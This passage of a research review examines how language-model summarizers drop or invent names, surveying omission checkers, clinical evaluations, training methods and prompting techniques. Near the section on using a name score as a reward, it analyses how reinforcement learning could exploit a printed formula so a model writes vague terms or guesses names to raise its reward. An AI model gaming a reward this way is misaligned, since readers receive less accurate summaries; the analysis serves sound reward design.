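The annotators often disagreed about what was lost. Their agreement was an F1 of only 0.17 when a match required the same words and the same type of loss, and 0.34 when partial overlap was enough. They agreed moderately on which sentences of the original had lost something (an alpha of 0.50). One annotator classed 90% of losses as oversimplifications and another classed 69%, so the split between the two types of loss also depends on the annotator.

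*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* suggests that how much experts agree on what a summary should include depends on the type of text. Experts rated how important it was for a summary to answer certain questions, such as what the main intervention was. The average rank correlation between experts was 0.46 for trial abstracts, 0.26 for related-work sections in language-processing papers, and 0.16 for astrophysics discussion sections. Trial abstracts follow firm conventions, so one list of questions can serve many readers, but for an astrophysics discussion the checker would have to ask the particular reader which questions matter.

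The study also tested which questions summaries by 13 models still answered as the length limit fell from 200 words to 10. The models' priorities correlated only weakly with the experts', at 0.35 or less for every model. For example, all three physicians gave the top rating to significant statistical results, but the models' summaries of trials mostly left out statistical significance when limited to fewer than about 100 words.

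### Salience learned from past summaries

Clinicians have summarized hospital stays for decades, and each summary records what its writer considered worth including. Lin and colleagues used 5,000 of these summaries to build OmitEHR, which looks for omissions in model-written summaries of patient records. It works in four steps:

1. **Labeling.** GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from the records with the clinicians' summaries. It marked 5.9% as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and the rest as unrelated.
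2. **Training.** A smaller model learned from these labels to predict how likely a clinician would be to include a sentence's content.
3. **Ranking.** For a new patient, the trained model scores every sentence in the record and keeps the top 100.
4. **Checking coverage.** A language model compares those 100 sentences with the generated summary and reports the ones it doesn't cover.

Lin and colleagues tested this on 25 hospital stays that Gemini 2.5 Pro had summarized. For comparison, they built a second pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence without learning from past summaries. For each stay, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each pipeline.

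| Result | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per summary confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Omissions per summary confirmed by both | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| Top-ranked candidates confirmed by at least one | 48% | 52% |

Past summaries seem to be a better guide than a general model's judgment once a checker looks beyond the first candidate. The clinicians confirmed an average of 5.64 out of ten candidates, but they did not search whole records, which averaged about 580 sentences. A summary may therefore contain many more omissions, and the share that OmitEHR finds is unknown. The test also covered only one hospital, and the two clinicians agreed moderately on OmitEHR's candidates (a kappa of 0.43).

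Clinicians judged 82% of the OmitEHR candidates they rejected to be unimportant, and said the summary already contained 37% of them. They rejected some for both reasons, but deciding what matters was clearly harder than checking what the summary already included.

OmitEHR may miss omitted names because it reports a sentence only if the summary contains nothing related to it. Suppose a record says that a patient takes apixaban and the summary says "a blood thinner". The coverage check would probably mark the sentence as indirectly related, so OmitEHR would not report it. A quarter of the 2,500 sentences it checked in the test got that label. A checker for names should look inside these sentences as well.

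### Omissions in clinical reviews

Lin and colleagues cite two clinical studies as evidence that omissions are more common than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries from a tool built into a hospital's record system. They mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations 5 times. One physician noted that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, even though it was in one of the summarized notes.

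These counts show only what physicians chose to mention, so they aren't error rates. The tool used the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output together. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits like this one, which may have caused some of the omissions. The tool also used the same instructions for emergency and primary care physicians, who need different information.

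Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewed summaries more systematically. Emergency physicians in training compared 100 of GPT-4's summaries with the original notes, and found omissions in 47% and hallucinations in 42%. Two features of the study make this comparison uncertain:

- Williams and colleagues counted statements that contradicted the note separately, as inaccuracies, and found them in 10% of summaries. Up to 52% of summaries may therefore have contained something false or unsupported, which is more than 47%.
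- Of the 48 hallucinations they describe, 15 were guesses at words that had been blacked out to protect patients' privacy. A hospital's own notes wouldn't have these gaps.

The omissions also had a higher average potential for harm than the hallucinations (0.67 against 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 7). The worst error, however, was a hallucination that attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. Most of the omissions were examination findings, scans and symptoms, and only a few were names in the narrow sense.

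Like research papers, clinical records are long, technical and full of details that a summary has to leave out. But a record collects notes by several people and often repeats passages, whereas a paper presents an argument and usually has an abstract. The next doctor's needs are also easier to predict than those of everyone who might read a paper. The clinical studies are good evidence that readers notice serious omissions, but the rates they report can't be applied to scientific summaries.

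OmitEHR's method could transfer more easily, because millions of papers have abstracts. A model trained on them might learn that the dataset used for testing usually belongs in the abstract. It would also learn to omit details that CONSORT asks for, because abstract writers often leave them out. And it would have to recognize from the surrounding text that a new method's name is important.

### Whether the reader can recover the name

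Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, an essay published in the journal *eLife* in October, argue that the amount a summary leaves out matters less than whether readers can recover it. They express the value of a summary of length L as

V(L) = R(L) × U(L) / C(L),

where R is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, C is the attention the summary takes to read, and U is whether the reader can act on it at all. Shortening a summary at first raises its value, because the cost falls faster than the recovery. Below a certain length, the summary no longer contains the conditions under which its claims hold, U collapses, and the value collapses with it.

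How much detail a summary needs depends on the reader and the question. Someone screening papers for a review needs only the direction of a finding, so "a blood thinner" might be enough to decide whether to open the paper. Someone writing a clinical guideline needs the drug, the dose and the patients. Spitale and Germani worry most about a summary written for screening that someone else later copies into a guideline. They call this a prediction because nobody has yet tracked a machine-written summary from its original purpose to its later uses. The formula is also an illustration and isn't based on measured values.

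They propose links to the source as the remedy, and three measures of how well the links work: the share of claims with a link (coverage), the effort needed to reach the relevant passage (depth), and whether the passage supports the claim (warrant). Links can make it less harmful to replace a name with a vague term. A reader who sees "a blood thinner" and wonders which one can find out in seconds by following a link to the right sentence.

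They help less with plain omission. If a summary reports only the result for warfarin, nothing prompts the reader to look for a second drug. All three measures also start from claims in the summary, so a summary that says only "A new model predicts a side effect in patients on warfarin" could score perfectly. A vague phrase is easier to tolerate when readers can recover the name through a precise link, but a list of required names is still needed.

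### A test for vague substitution

Suppose that a required name is missing and the summary has a more general phrase in its place. Two questions help to decide whether the phrase is good enough:

1. Can the intended reader still tell which thing the source named?
2. Would a different thing fit the same words?

The phrase passes if the first answer is yes and the second is no. The checker should read it in context, because an earlier sentence may have given the name.

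| Source | Summary | Can the reader identify it? | Would something else fit? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third molars | Wisdom teeth | Yes | No | Acceptable |
| Apixaban | A blood thinner | No | Yes, warfarin | Name lost |
| MIMIC-IV | Hospital records | No | Yes, eICU | Name lost |
| Short IBD Questionnaire | A survey | No | Yes, any other questionnaire | Name lost |
| Apixaban | The drug with the lower AUROC | No | No | Name lost |

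The last row shows why one question isn't enough. Only apixaban fits the description, but a reader without the paper can't work out which drug it is.

To answer the second question, the checker can imagine a small change to the source and ask whether the summary would have to change too. If the researchers had used eICU instead of MIMIC-IV, "hospital records" would still be accurate, so the phrase doesn't identify the database.

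Karkehabadi and colleagues automated a similar idea. Their program replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, leaves the summary unchanged, and measures how much less probable a language model finds the summary:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source),

where ℓ is the average log probability per token. A large drop suggests that the summary includes the fact, and a drop near zero suggests that it doesn't. They tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one version that included a chosen fact and one that omitted it. With several alternatives per fact, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83 for four models, compared with 0.64 for the best method that only read the texts.

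However, rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the probability. After Karkehabadi and colleagues corrected for this using one alternative per fact, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.62, where 0.50 is chance. The facts tested were reasons, qualifications, quantities and comparisons, so the method's accuracy on names is unknown. The method also requires someone to choose which facts to test.

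## Training a summarizer to keep names

Training has been more effective at removing invented names than at restoring missing ones. Researchers have cleaned the training data, taught models to list names before writing, hidden names for the model to fill in, and rewarded summaries for their score on names. Most of these methods reduced the number of invented names, but in tests on complete collections, the largest reported gain in reference recall was only 1.4 percentage points.

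Most of the results come from BART and PEGASUS and date from 2021 to 2023, so the scores are out of date. The methods are still useful to people who fine-tune their own summarizer, perhaps because they work with hospital records that can't leave the premises. Most of the methods require control over the model's training, so they are little use to people who rely on a commercial chatbot.

### Filtering the training data

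The simplest method is to delete the examples that teach a model to invent names. Nan and colleagues ran an NER tool on the reference summaries of three news collections and deleted every sentence with a name that the source didn't contain. XSum summaries have only one sentence each, so they had to delete the whole example. This left 135,155 of XSum's 203,540 training examples. On CNN/Daily Mail, the filter removed about 0.1% of the examples and shortened the average summary from 3.90 to 3.77 sentences.

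They then fine-tuned BART five times on each version of the data. The table shows the averages, along with two additions meant to teach the model which names to choose. In all the test examples, the source contains every name in the reference summary.

| Training | XSum, source precision | XSum, reference recall | CNN/Daily Mail, source precision | CNN/Daily Mail, reference recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
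| Original data | 93.6% | 80.3% | 99.4% | 75.4% |
| Filtered data | 98.2% | 79.6% | 99.9% | 74.9% |
| Filtered data and a name classifier | 98.2% | 79.8% | 99.9% | 75.5% |
| Filtered data, names listed first | 99.0% | 80.0% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

On XSum, filtering cut the share of unsupported names from 6.4% to 1.8%. Nan and colleagues' figures show a small drop in reference recall on all three collections, although they write that filtering generally improved the other scores for names, including recall. On XSum, the drop means about one more missing name for every 140 in the reference summaries.

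Reference recall understates the loss. In the coffee example from the section on causes, the filtered model dropped two correct countries along with the invented "UK" and lost no recall. In another example, the original model wrote about "Wales midfielder Becky Lawrence". The filtered model named no player and began, "It's been a great few weeks for me as a player-manager". It did better on a story about police cameras, where it replaced Pembrokeshire with Powys.

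Filtering would probably do more damage to scientific data. When Xiao and Carenini kept only examples in which every name in the reference summary appeared in the source paper, 33% of arXiv's training examples and 27% of PubMed's remained. The average number of names per arXiv abstract fell from 6.0 to 2.3, and a model trained on such abstracts may learn to name fewer things. Many of the rejected names may have been in the paper under another spelling. Anyone who filters scientific data should therefore match abbreviations and variants first, then check how many names per summary remain.

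### Labeling examples instead of deleting them

A model can also learn from flawed examples if they are labeled as flawed. Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control*, calculated the source precision of each reference summary and sorted the examples into three groups of roughly equal size. They put a code for low, medium or high precision in front of each source and fine-tuned BART on all of them. When summarizing a new text, they always put the "high" code in front of it.

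They compared this with filtering on XSum:

| Training | Source precision | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BART, original data | 54.1% | 44.8 |
| BART with codes | 59.4% | 43.8 |
| BART, filtered data | 70.5% | 42.2 |

The codes removed fewer unsupported names than filtering but kept the summaries closer to the references. That isn't necessarily an advantage on XSum, where the references contain many unsupported names. On PubMed, the codes raised source precision from 74.3% to 76.4%, and ROUGE-1 hardly changed.

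Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model had become more precise by including fewer names. BART's summaries had almost the same average number of names with and without the codes, which is good evidence that the gain in precision didn't come from leaving names out. But the researchers didn't measure reference recall, so the model could still have replaced an important name with a minor one.

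In one of their examples, the model with the low code wrote that a dolphin had become stranded "off the coast of Spain", and with the high code it named Andalucia, which is more specific. In another, a story about a wrestling video game, ordinary BART correctly said that the E3 gaming show was in Los Angeles. The article didn't mention the city, and the model with codes left it out.

Four annotators judged summaries of 50 XSum articles. The codes raised the share of faithful summaries from 15% to 28% and cut the share with unsupported content from 54% to 41%. The share that misrepresented something in the source barely changed (39% and 37%), so there is no sign that the codes help with misplaced names.

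For PubMed, the "high" group included abstracts with a source precision as low as 0.5, so the model learned to imitate abstracts in which up to half the names seemed unsupported. Better matching of medical names would make the labels more useful.

### Choosing the names first

Filters and codes teach a model which names to avoid, but not which ones a summary needs. Nan and colleagues tried to teach this with a classifier. It labels each token of the source as the beginning of a name that the reference summary also contains, as a later part of such a name, or as neither. BART learns this task and summarizing together, by minimizing

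L = L_summary + α × L_names,

where α sets the weight of the classifier's errors. They used 0.15 for XSum and 0.3 for the other two collections.

Their other addition, JAENS, has the model write a list of names and then the summary, with no separate classifier. For the invented bleeding abstract, it might write "MIMIC-IV, AUROC, warfarin, apixaban" and then a sentence that uses them. On CNN/Daily Mail, this raised reference recall by one point over the original model, but ROUGE-1 fell from 43.7 to 42.4. On Newsroom, recall fell from 68.5% to 66.8%, so listing names first doesn't reliably prevent omissions.

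Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed the same idea further in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*. Their plan is an ordered chain of the names, dates and numbers in the summary. They gave PEGASUS another million steps of general training with such chains, then fine-tuned it to write a chain before each summary. The F1 score for its names, measured against the reference summaries, rose from 49.9% to 53.2% on CNN/Daily Mail and from 53.5% to 55.5% on XSum. It also rose on a set of chat conversations and a set of US congressional bills.

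Planning alone did not make the names more faithful. The chains in the training data come from the reference summaries, so the model also learns to plan names that aren't in the source. Narayan and colleagues had a program delete anything from the plan that it couldn't find in the source before the model wrote the summary.

In one example, the football club Walsall signed Luke Leahy from Falkirk on a two-year contract, according to the reference summary. The model's plan was "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two". The program removed "Liam" and "two", and the model wrote, "Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer." This summary leaves out the wrong first name, but a check of names and numbers wouldn't show whether the free transfer was invented.

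The effect on the match with the reference summary depends on what the reference contains. The table splits XSum's test examples by whether every name, date and number in the reference also appears in the source.

| Model | All in the source: source precision | All in the source: F1 with reference | Some not in the source: source precision | Some not in the source: F1 with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
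| PEGASUS | 80.0% | 60.9% | 36.1% | 50.2% |
| With a plan | 75.1% | 63.0% | 35.7% | 52.1% |
| With an edited plan | 94.3% | 64.4% | 74.6% | 33.7% |
| With an edited plan and filtered training data | 94.3% | 65.1% | 82.6% | 31.2% |

In the first group, editing the plan improved both scores. In the second, F1 fell steeply because the program deleted names that appear in the reference summaries. People still rated the last model more faithful than PEGASUS in the second group, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.15. In the first group, the models' ratings were too close to tell apart with 50 documents.

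Adding names to a plan might prevent omissions, which deleting names can't do. When Narayan and colleagues gave the model the names from the reference summary as its plan, the F1 of the names in its summaries was 98.6% on XSum and 97.3% on CNN/Daily Mail. The model usually includes a name once it is in the plan, so the main difficulty is choosing the names. Someone with a list of required names, such as a trial's drug and comparator, could insert them into the plan.

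The summary may still attach an inserted name to the wrong fact. In a story about Lord Browne, the former chief executive of BP, Narayan and colleagues changed the plan to "Brent Crude" and "Unions". The model used both names but attributed a warning about oil companies' costs to "the former chief executive of the Unions".

### Hiding names for the model to restore

Berezin and Batura set out to reduce omission in scientific summaries. Their training has three stages:

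1. Train an extractor to find scientific names, using the abstracts in SciERC.
2. Use it to mark the names in 215,912 arXiv papers, hide each with a probability of one half, and train BART to restore them.
3. Fine-tune BART to write the papers' abstracts.

In the second stage, a sentence from the bleeding study might become "On new patients the network reached an ___ of 0.84 for warfarin and 0.71 for ___." The usual version of this exercise hides words at random, so most of the blanks replace ordinary words. Berezin and Batura trained a second BART model that way for comparison.

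| Score | Names hidden | Random words hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Source precision | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Source recall | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The method halved the share of unsupported names, from 14% to 7%, but hardly affected omission. Recall differed by only 0.01, which could easily be chance in a single comparison. The paper's two example summaries have recalls of 0.49 and 0.20, which makes the method look far more effective against omission than it was on average.

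Even the gain in precision is uncertain. The model with hidden names trained for 20,000 steps and the other for 25,000, so the models differ in more than one way. Berezin and Batura take the shorter training as a sign that their method learns faster. Their extractor, which had a macro F1 of only 0.51, chose which words to hide. If it also counted the names in the test, the model with hidden names had been trained on the same expressions that raise its test score. Both models had much lower ROUGE scores than the best summarizers of the time, which reached about 0.47, so the method might help a stronger model less.

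Hiding names plausibly teaches a model to copy them. If a paper mentions a dataset three times and the program hides each mention independently with probability one half, at least one mention stays visible in seven cases out of eight, and the model can copy the name from there. But if the paper mentions the dataset only once, hiding that mention forces the model to guess. A repeat of the experiment could avoid this by hiding a name only when another mention of it stays visible.

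Berezin and Batura also noticed that summaries included fewer names as their ROUGE scores improved during training, and they looked for a compromise between the two. Researchers who fine-tune a summarizer commonly keep the version with the best ROUGE score, as Nan and colleagues did, but that version may omit more names than an earlier one. Measuring reference recall for each saved version takes little work and would reveal the problem.

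### Copying whole names

The section on causes described how a long name can lose to a vague phrase because the model has to get every token right. Xiao and Carenini's SpanCopy avoids this by letting PEGASUS copy a whole name in one step. An NER tool first lists the names in the source. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary and every name on the list, and a gate g estimates whether a copied name should come next:

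probabilities = softmax[(1 − g) × token scores, g × name scores]

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Copying "artificial neural network" takes one choice instead of three or more, so the summarizer can't drop the middle word.

These are the results on the complete collections:

| Collection | Source precision, PEGASUS | Source precision, SpanCopy | Reference recall, PEGASUS | Reference recall, SpanCopy |
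|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 89.9% | 91.9% | 46.9% | 43.2% |
| XSum | 41.2% | 41.9% | 41.1% | 39.9% |
| PubMed | 67.0% | 68.9% | 22.1% | 23.5% |
| arXiv | 52.7% | 56.9% | 21.0% | 20.7% |

SpanCopy reduced invention most on arXiv, but its summaries there still omitted about four in five of the names in the abstracts. Both scores improved only on PubMed. Copying makes a name easier to write once the model has selected it, but the model must still select from an average of 158 names in an arXiv paper. The component Xiao and Carenini added to help with this selection lowered recall on arXiv slightly further, to 20.0%.

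Copying mostly works better with clean training data. On the filtered XSum examples, SpanCopy raised source precision from 77.3% to 84.3% and reference recall from 59.1% to 61.3%. On the filtered arXiv examples, precision rose from 68.1% to 72.1% and recall from 37.7% to 39.5%. A model can't learn to copy a name that the source doesn't contain, so reference summaries full of such names probably teach it to copy less. PubMed was again different. On its filtered examples, SpanCopy was barely more precise than PEGASUS, and its recall was a point lower.

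SpanCopy improved on PEGASUS's vague description of the Portsmouth statue as "a Falklands War marine in Hampshire". Its version has "a Royal Marine marching across the Falklands in Portsmouth", which restores both names but seems to put the Falklands in Portsmouth.

### Training the model to be more certain of names

More recently, Shen, Liang and Xuan (2025), in *INFORME*, tried to make names stand out inside the model by adding two kinds of penalty to BART's training. One is based on the model's uncertainty about the tokens of a name, measured as entropy. The other compares the model's internal representations of the source and the reference summary, to emphasize the parts of the source most relevant to the summary. The trained summarizer works like ordinary BART and needs no NER tool.

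One of the authors compared its summaries with ordinary BART's for 60 articles from each of two collections and judged which were more informative:

| Collection | New method better | Ordinary BART better | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 18 | 11 | 31 |
| XSum | 19 | 9 | 32 |

If the two models were equally informative, splits at least this uneven would occur by chance about 26% of the time for CNN/Daily Mail and 9% for XSum. The result is encouraging but weak, especially because the only rater had helped develop the method. Informativeness also covers more than names, and Shen and colleagues did not count how many names each model left out.

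On XSum, the new model's 60 summaries contained eight unsupported names, compared with two for ordinary BART. Five of the eight were true, two were false and one could not be confirmed or ruled out. Total errors still fell from 34 to 30 because other kinds became rarer. Shen and colleagues see the true additions as a strength, because human writers also draw on outside knowledge. In a scientific summary, that argument applies only to background facts, not to guesses about the study.

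The increase isn't surprising. XSum's reference summaries contain names that the source articles don't support, and training a model to be more certain of those names may also make it guess more confidently. Filtering the training data first might prevent this.

### Using a score for names as a reward

The methods so far teach a model to imitate reference summaries. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own summaries, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In 2025, Katwe and colleagues used the Entity Hallucination Index (EHI) as the score. For each summary, the update to the model is proportional to

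EHI × the gradient of log P(summary | source),

where the gradient is the direction of change that raises the summary's probability fastest. They adjusted the scores within each batch of summaries to keep training stable. The model was Flan-T5-Large, and the texts were meeting transcripts, cut into overlapping pieces of up to 950 tokens because the model could read only 1,024 at a time.

They report that EHI ranged from 0 to about 0.55 before training and from 0.3 to 0.6 afterwards. In their example, the first summary mentions a new deal between IBM and Oracle, although the transcript doesn't mention IBM. The second mentions an existing agreement with Oracle and Microsoft. Ranges and one example are weak evidence, and they don't show whether the model also omitted fewer names.

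Reinforcement learning tends to exploit any weakness in the score. The table applies Katwe and colleagues' 2026 formula to the example from the section on scoring, where the paper has ten names and the reference summary has four of them. For a summary without names, one term of the formula is 0/0, which the table counts as 0.

| Names in the summary | EHI |
|---|---|
| One correct name that is also in the reference | 0.44 |
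| None | 0.40 |
| One correct name that the reference leaves out | 0.38 |
| One invented name | 0.30 |

Compared with naming nothing, a name from the reference raises the reward by 0.04 and an invented one lowers it by 0.10. By the rule in the section on causes, writing a name therefore raises the expected reward only if the name is at least 71% likely to be right. A model that is 60% sure of a drug's name would get a higher average reward by writing "a medicine". The rewards in the 2025 experiment may have been calculated differently, so this is a risk of the printed formula and doesn't show what the trained model did.

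Other scores can encourage a model to invent names. Suppose the reward is the F1 of source precision and reference recall, and the summary so far has one of the reference's four names. Adding a second correct name raises the reward from 0.40 to 0.67, while adding an invented one lowers it only to 0.33. A guess therefore raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is above 20%. This threshold is easier to control with a reward that adds points for each required name and subtracts points for each invented one.

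An outside test gives some reason for concern about omission. In *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge*, Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025) evaluated four small models that Katwe's team had entered in a meeting-minutes competition. GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how well the minutes covered the main topics.

| Minutes by | Project meetings | European Parliament sessions |
|---|---|---|
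| Katwe's four models | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Shinde and colleagues concluded that the models' text for project meetings was well formed but often lacked essential information. This doesn't prove that the reward caused the loss, because the competition had no versions of the same models without the reward. The models' minutes for these meetings also averaged only 36 to 78 words, against 429 for the human ones, which left little room for detail. The judge was also unreliable, as its coverage ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's.

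The project meetings were also a strange choice for training a model on names, because the publishers of the transcripts had replaced the names of people, organizations, projects and places with codes such as PERSON14 to protect privacy. A reward for keeping names would need to be tested on texts that still contain them.

Katwe and colleagues suggest that their newer composite index could also be used in training, because its formula is differentiable, meaning that small changes in its terms change the score smoothly. But the terms come from counts of names, which change in whole steps, so a model would still have to learn from complete summaries and their scores, with the same risk of gaming the index. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Entity Hallucination Index for Text Summarization*, a video article from January 2026, again reports better accuracy on names in meeting transcripts.

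### Tuning newer language models

Work on newer models has moved toward broader goals than keeping names. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, partly on scientific text. The model was given the abstracts of several papers and had to write a related-work paragraph of about five sentences. It wrote eight versions for each set of abstracts, and the training method, GRPO, reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

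The instructions also required the model to cite every referenced paper. A program can check this exactly because each paper has its own citation marker, and it could check for a list of required drugs or datasets in the same way. Rewarding a summary for covering the right topics is less likely to keep names, since "a blood thinner" and "apixaban" belong to the same topic.

*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) works with spans of text instead of whole summaries. This suits errors in names, because one wrong word needs correcting without changing the rest of the summary. But an omitted name has no span in the summary to mark, so this training would also need examples that show where a vague phrase should have been a name.

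Filtering is the easiest of the older methods to use with a newer model because it changes only the training examples. Listing the names first is also easy to adapt, since any model that writes text can learn to write a list before a summary. SpanCopy is harder to adapt because it changes how the model chooses each word.

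## Keeping names without retraining the model

People who summarize with a commercial chatbot can't retrain it, but they control the prompt, the input text and what they do with the drafts. In tests so far, giving the model a plain list of the names that the summary needs has helped a little or not at all, and it led one model to invent more names. Models also ignore part of the list, so someone still has to check the draft against it.

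### Listing names in the prompt

Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024), in *SPEER*, tested lists on the summaries that clinicians write when a patient leaves the hospital. The notes for one stay mention 473 different diagnoses, treatments and tests on average, and only 5.7% of these concepts (about 27) reach the clinician's summary. A small classifier chose the concepts that seemed to belong there. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and Zephyr, then wrote summaries in three ways:

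- without guidance
- with the chosen concepts listed in the prompt
- with SPEER, which puts double curly brackets around the chosen concepts in the notes and has the model write down the concepts for each sentence just before the sentence itself

The table shows averages over three sets of hospital records. Recall covers only those concepts in the clinician's summary that the notes support.

| Model | Guidance | Reference recall | Unsupported mentions |
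|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 33.9% | 12.6% |
| Mistral | List in the prompt | 40.1% | 15.1% |
| Mistral | SPEER | 43.0% | 7.8% |
| Zephyr | None | 38.6% | 13.8% |
| Zephyr | List in the prompt | 41.5% | 13.2% |
| Zephyr | SPEER | 43.9% | 8.4% |

The list raised recall for both models, but Mistral also invented more names. On records from a hospital that the models had not seen in training, the list raised Mistral's recall only from 23.0% to 23.6%, while unsupported mentions rose from 11.6% to 17.1%. Adams and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the list and neglected how the notes used each concept. A separate score for the faithfulness of whole sentences fits this explanation. It fell with the list and rose with SPEER, which uses brackets in the notes to show the model where to find the facts that go with a name.

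Summaries written from a list contained only about 60% of the listed concepts, and SPEER raised this to 63% for Mistral and 68% for Zephyr. Narayan and colleagues' model used nearly every name in its plan, but its summaries were much shorter. A short list of essential names is probably easier for a model to follow than a long one.

SPEER combines prompting with training, since both models were trained on each format using about 167,000 hospital stays. Chatbot users can copy the brackets and the sentence-by-sentence lists, but they may not get the same gains without that training.

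A closer test of prompting alone gave a worse result. In *Divide-Prompt-Refine*, Lin, Menke and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, write abstracts for biomedical articles without extra training. The model summarized the background, objectives, methods, results and conclusions separately and merged the pieces. In some versions, the prompt for each piece also listed its five or ten most central medical terms.

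| Prompt | Share of the original abstract's UMLS concepts in the new one |
|---|---|
| Short | 26.6% |
| Detailed | 24.7% |
| Detailed, with 5 terms | 24.5% |
| Detailed, with 10 terms | 23.1% |
| Structured | 25.1% |
| Structured, with the model listing important names first | 24.9% |

Neither adding terms nor having the model list names before writing helped. This may be partly because a program ranked the terms by how central they were to the text, whereas SPEER's classifier had learned from clinicians' summaries which concepts to keep. The abstracts written with the short prompt were also only about half as long as the authors' own, which left less room for names. A larger model with a well-chosen list could do better, but this experiment didn't test one.

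Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, repeated one or two sentences of the source at the end of the prompt. Six open models summarized eight abstracts about yeast, and the repetition made their summaries share more words with the abstracts, even when the sentences were chosen at random. The study measured word overlap and did not count names, but repeating the sentence that contains an essential name is easy to try.

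### Asking for kinds of names

A user who doesn't yet know which names a paper contains can ask for kinds of names. Fang, Hao and Zhang (2026), in *Which Sections of a Research Paper Best Reveal Its Research Methods?*, did this with DeepSeek-V3.2 because they needed to shorten papers from library and information science for classifiers with small input limits. Their prompt had two steps:

1. Extract up to 400 words of explicitly stated evidence about the study's design, data, software, models, parameters and evaluation metrics.
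2. Write a summary of about 220 words from that evidence alone, and keep variable names and parameters exactly as written.

Fang and colleagues checked the results by hand and call them highly reliable, but this overall judgment doesn't show how many names the summaries kept.

Two instructions in their prompt would be worth changing if someone has to check the summary. The prompt told the model to perform the first step internally, so the user never saw the extracted evidence. If the model printed it, the user could tell whether the model missed a name in the paper or found it and then left it out. The prompt also told the model not to mention missing information. If the model instead has to write "metric: not stated", the user knows what to look up.

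Detailed prompts may help larger models slightly. Liu and colleagues tested several such prompts on 120 texts with the five models in their comparison, including GPT-5.4. The table shows how often raters preferred the human summary to a model's, so lower figures are better for the models.

| Prompt | Human summary more informative | Human summary more faithful |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 75% | 74% |
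| Detailed instructions | 71% | 68% |
| Detailed instructions, with the main claims listed first | 66% | 65% |

In the third version, the model had to list the three to five most important claims, find the evidence for each, and write the summary from that list. With 120 texts, differences of a few points could be chance. The ratings also cover all information, so they don't show whether the longer prompts kept more names. Still, detailed instructions made Llama 3.2 3B worse and may have made these much larger models better, so results from very small models are a poor guide to current chatbots.

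### Splitting a long paper

In *AstroMLab 5*, Ting, Accomazzi and colleagues (2025) summarized 408,590 astrophysics papers. They began in late 2023 by giving the model whole papers, but the summaries often left out important details, especially about methods. They then split each paper at section boundaries into pieces of about 10,000 characters. The model compressed the pieces in order, with the earlier compressed pieces as context, and they prompted it to preserve technical terms for expert readers.

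Splitting increased the number of tokens severalfold. The summaries cost more than $50,000 in total, or about 12 cents per paper. Ting and colleagues considered the method necessary for the models of 2023 and later kept it for consistency. They don't report how many details it preserved, so its value for current models is uncertain.

Long papers are still harder for newer models. Liu and colleagues divided research papers into thirds by length and had language models rate summaries for informativeness on a five-point scale. Human summaries scored 0.18 points higher than machine-written ones on the shortest papers and 0.54 points higher on the longest. This is a reason to try splitting long papers, but the test did not include that method.

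Where the text is divided also affects how many concepts the summary keeps. In Lin, Menke and colleagues' experiment, grouping text by its section headings preserved 22.9% of the original abstract's concepts, compared with 26.2% for six pieces of roughly equal length. The best method, which labeled each paragraph by the role of its first sentence, such as describing a method or reporting a result, preserved only slightly more (26.6%). Many of the articles were types that often lack an abstract, such as letters and case reports, so their headings may have been less useful than those of a typical research paper.

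Splitting the text adds stages at which a name can disappear. If each stage keeps a needed name 90% of the time, three stages keep it only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The final stage can't restore a lost name because it receives only the shortened pieces. To avoid this, a user can have the model list the names in each piece of the original text, then add the combined list to the final prompt.

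### Adding names over several rounds

*From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) introduces Chain of Density, a method that adds names while the summary is being written. It uses a single prompt to have GPT-4 write a deliberately vague summary of about 80 words and then revise it in rounds. In each round, the model adds one to three important missing names without dropping earlier ones. It keeps the summary the same length by merging sentences and removing filler.

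Adams and colleagues tried this on 100 news articles. Four of the researchers then read all five versions of each summary and voted for the best.

| Version | Names per summary | Names per 100 tokens | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.3% |
| Round 2 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 30.8% |
| Round 3 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 23.0% |
| Round 4 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 22.5% |
| Round 5 | 12.1 | 16.7 | 15.5% |
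| GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt | 8.5 | 12.2 | not included |
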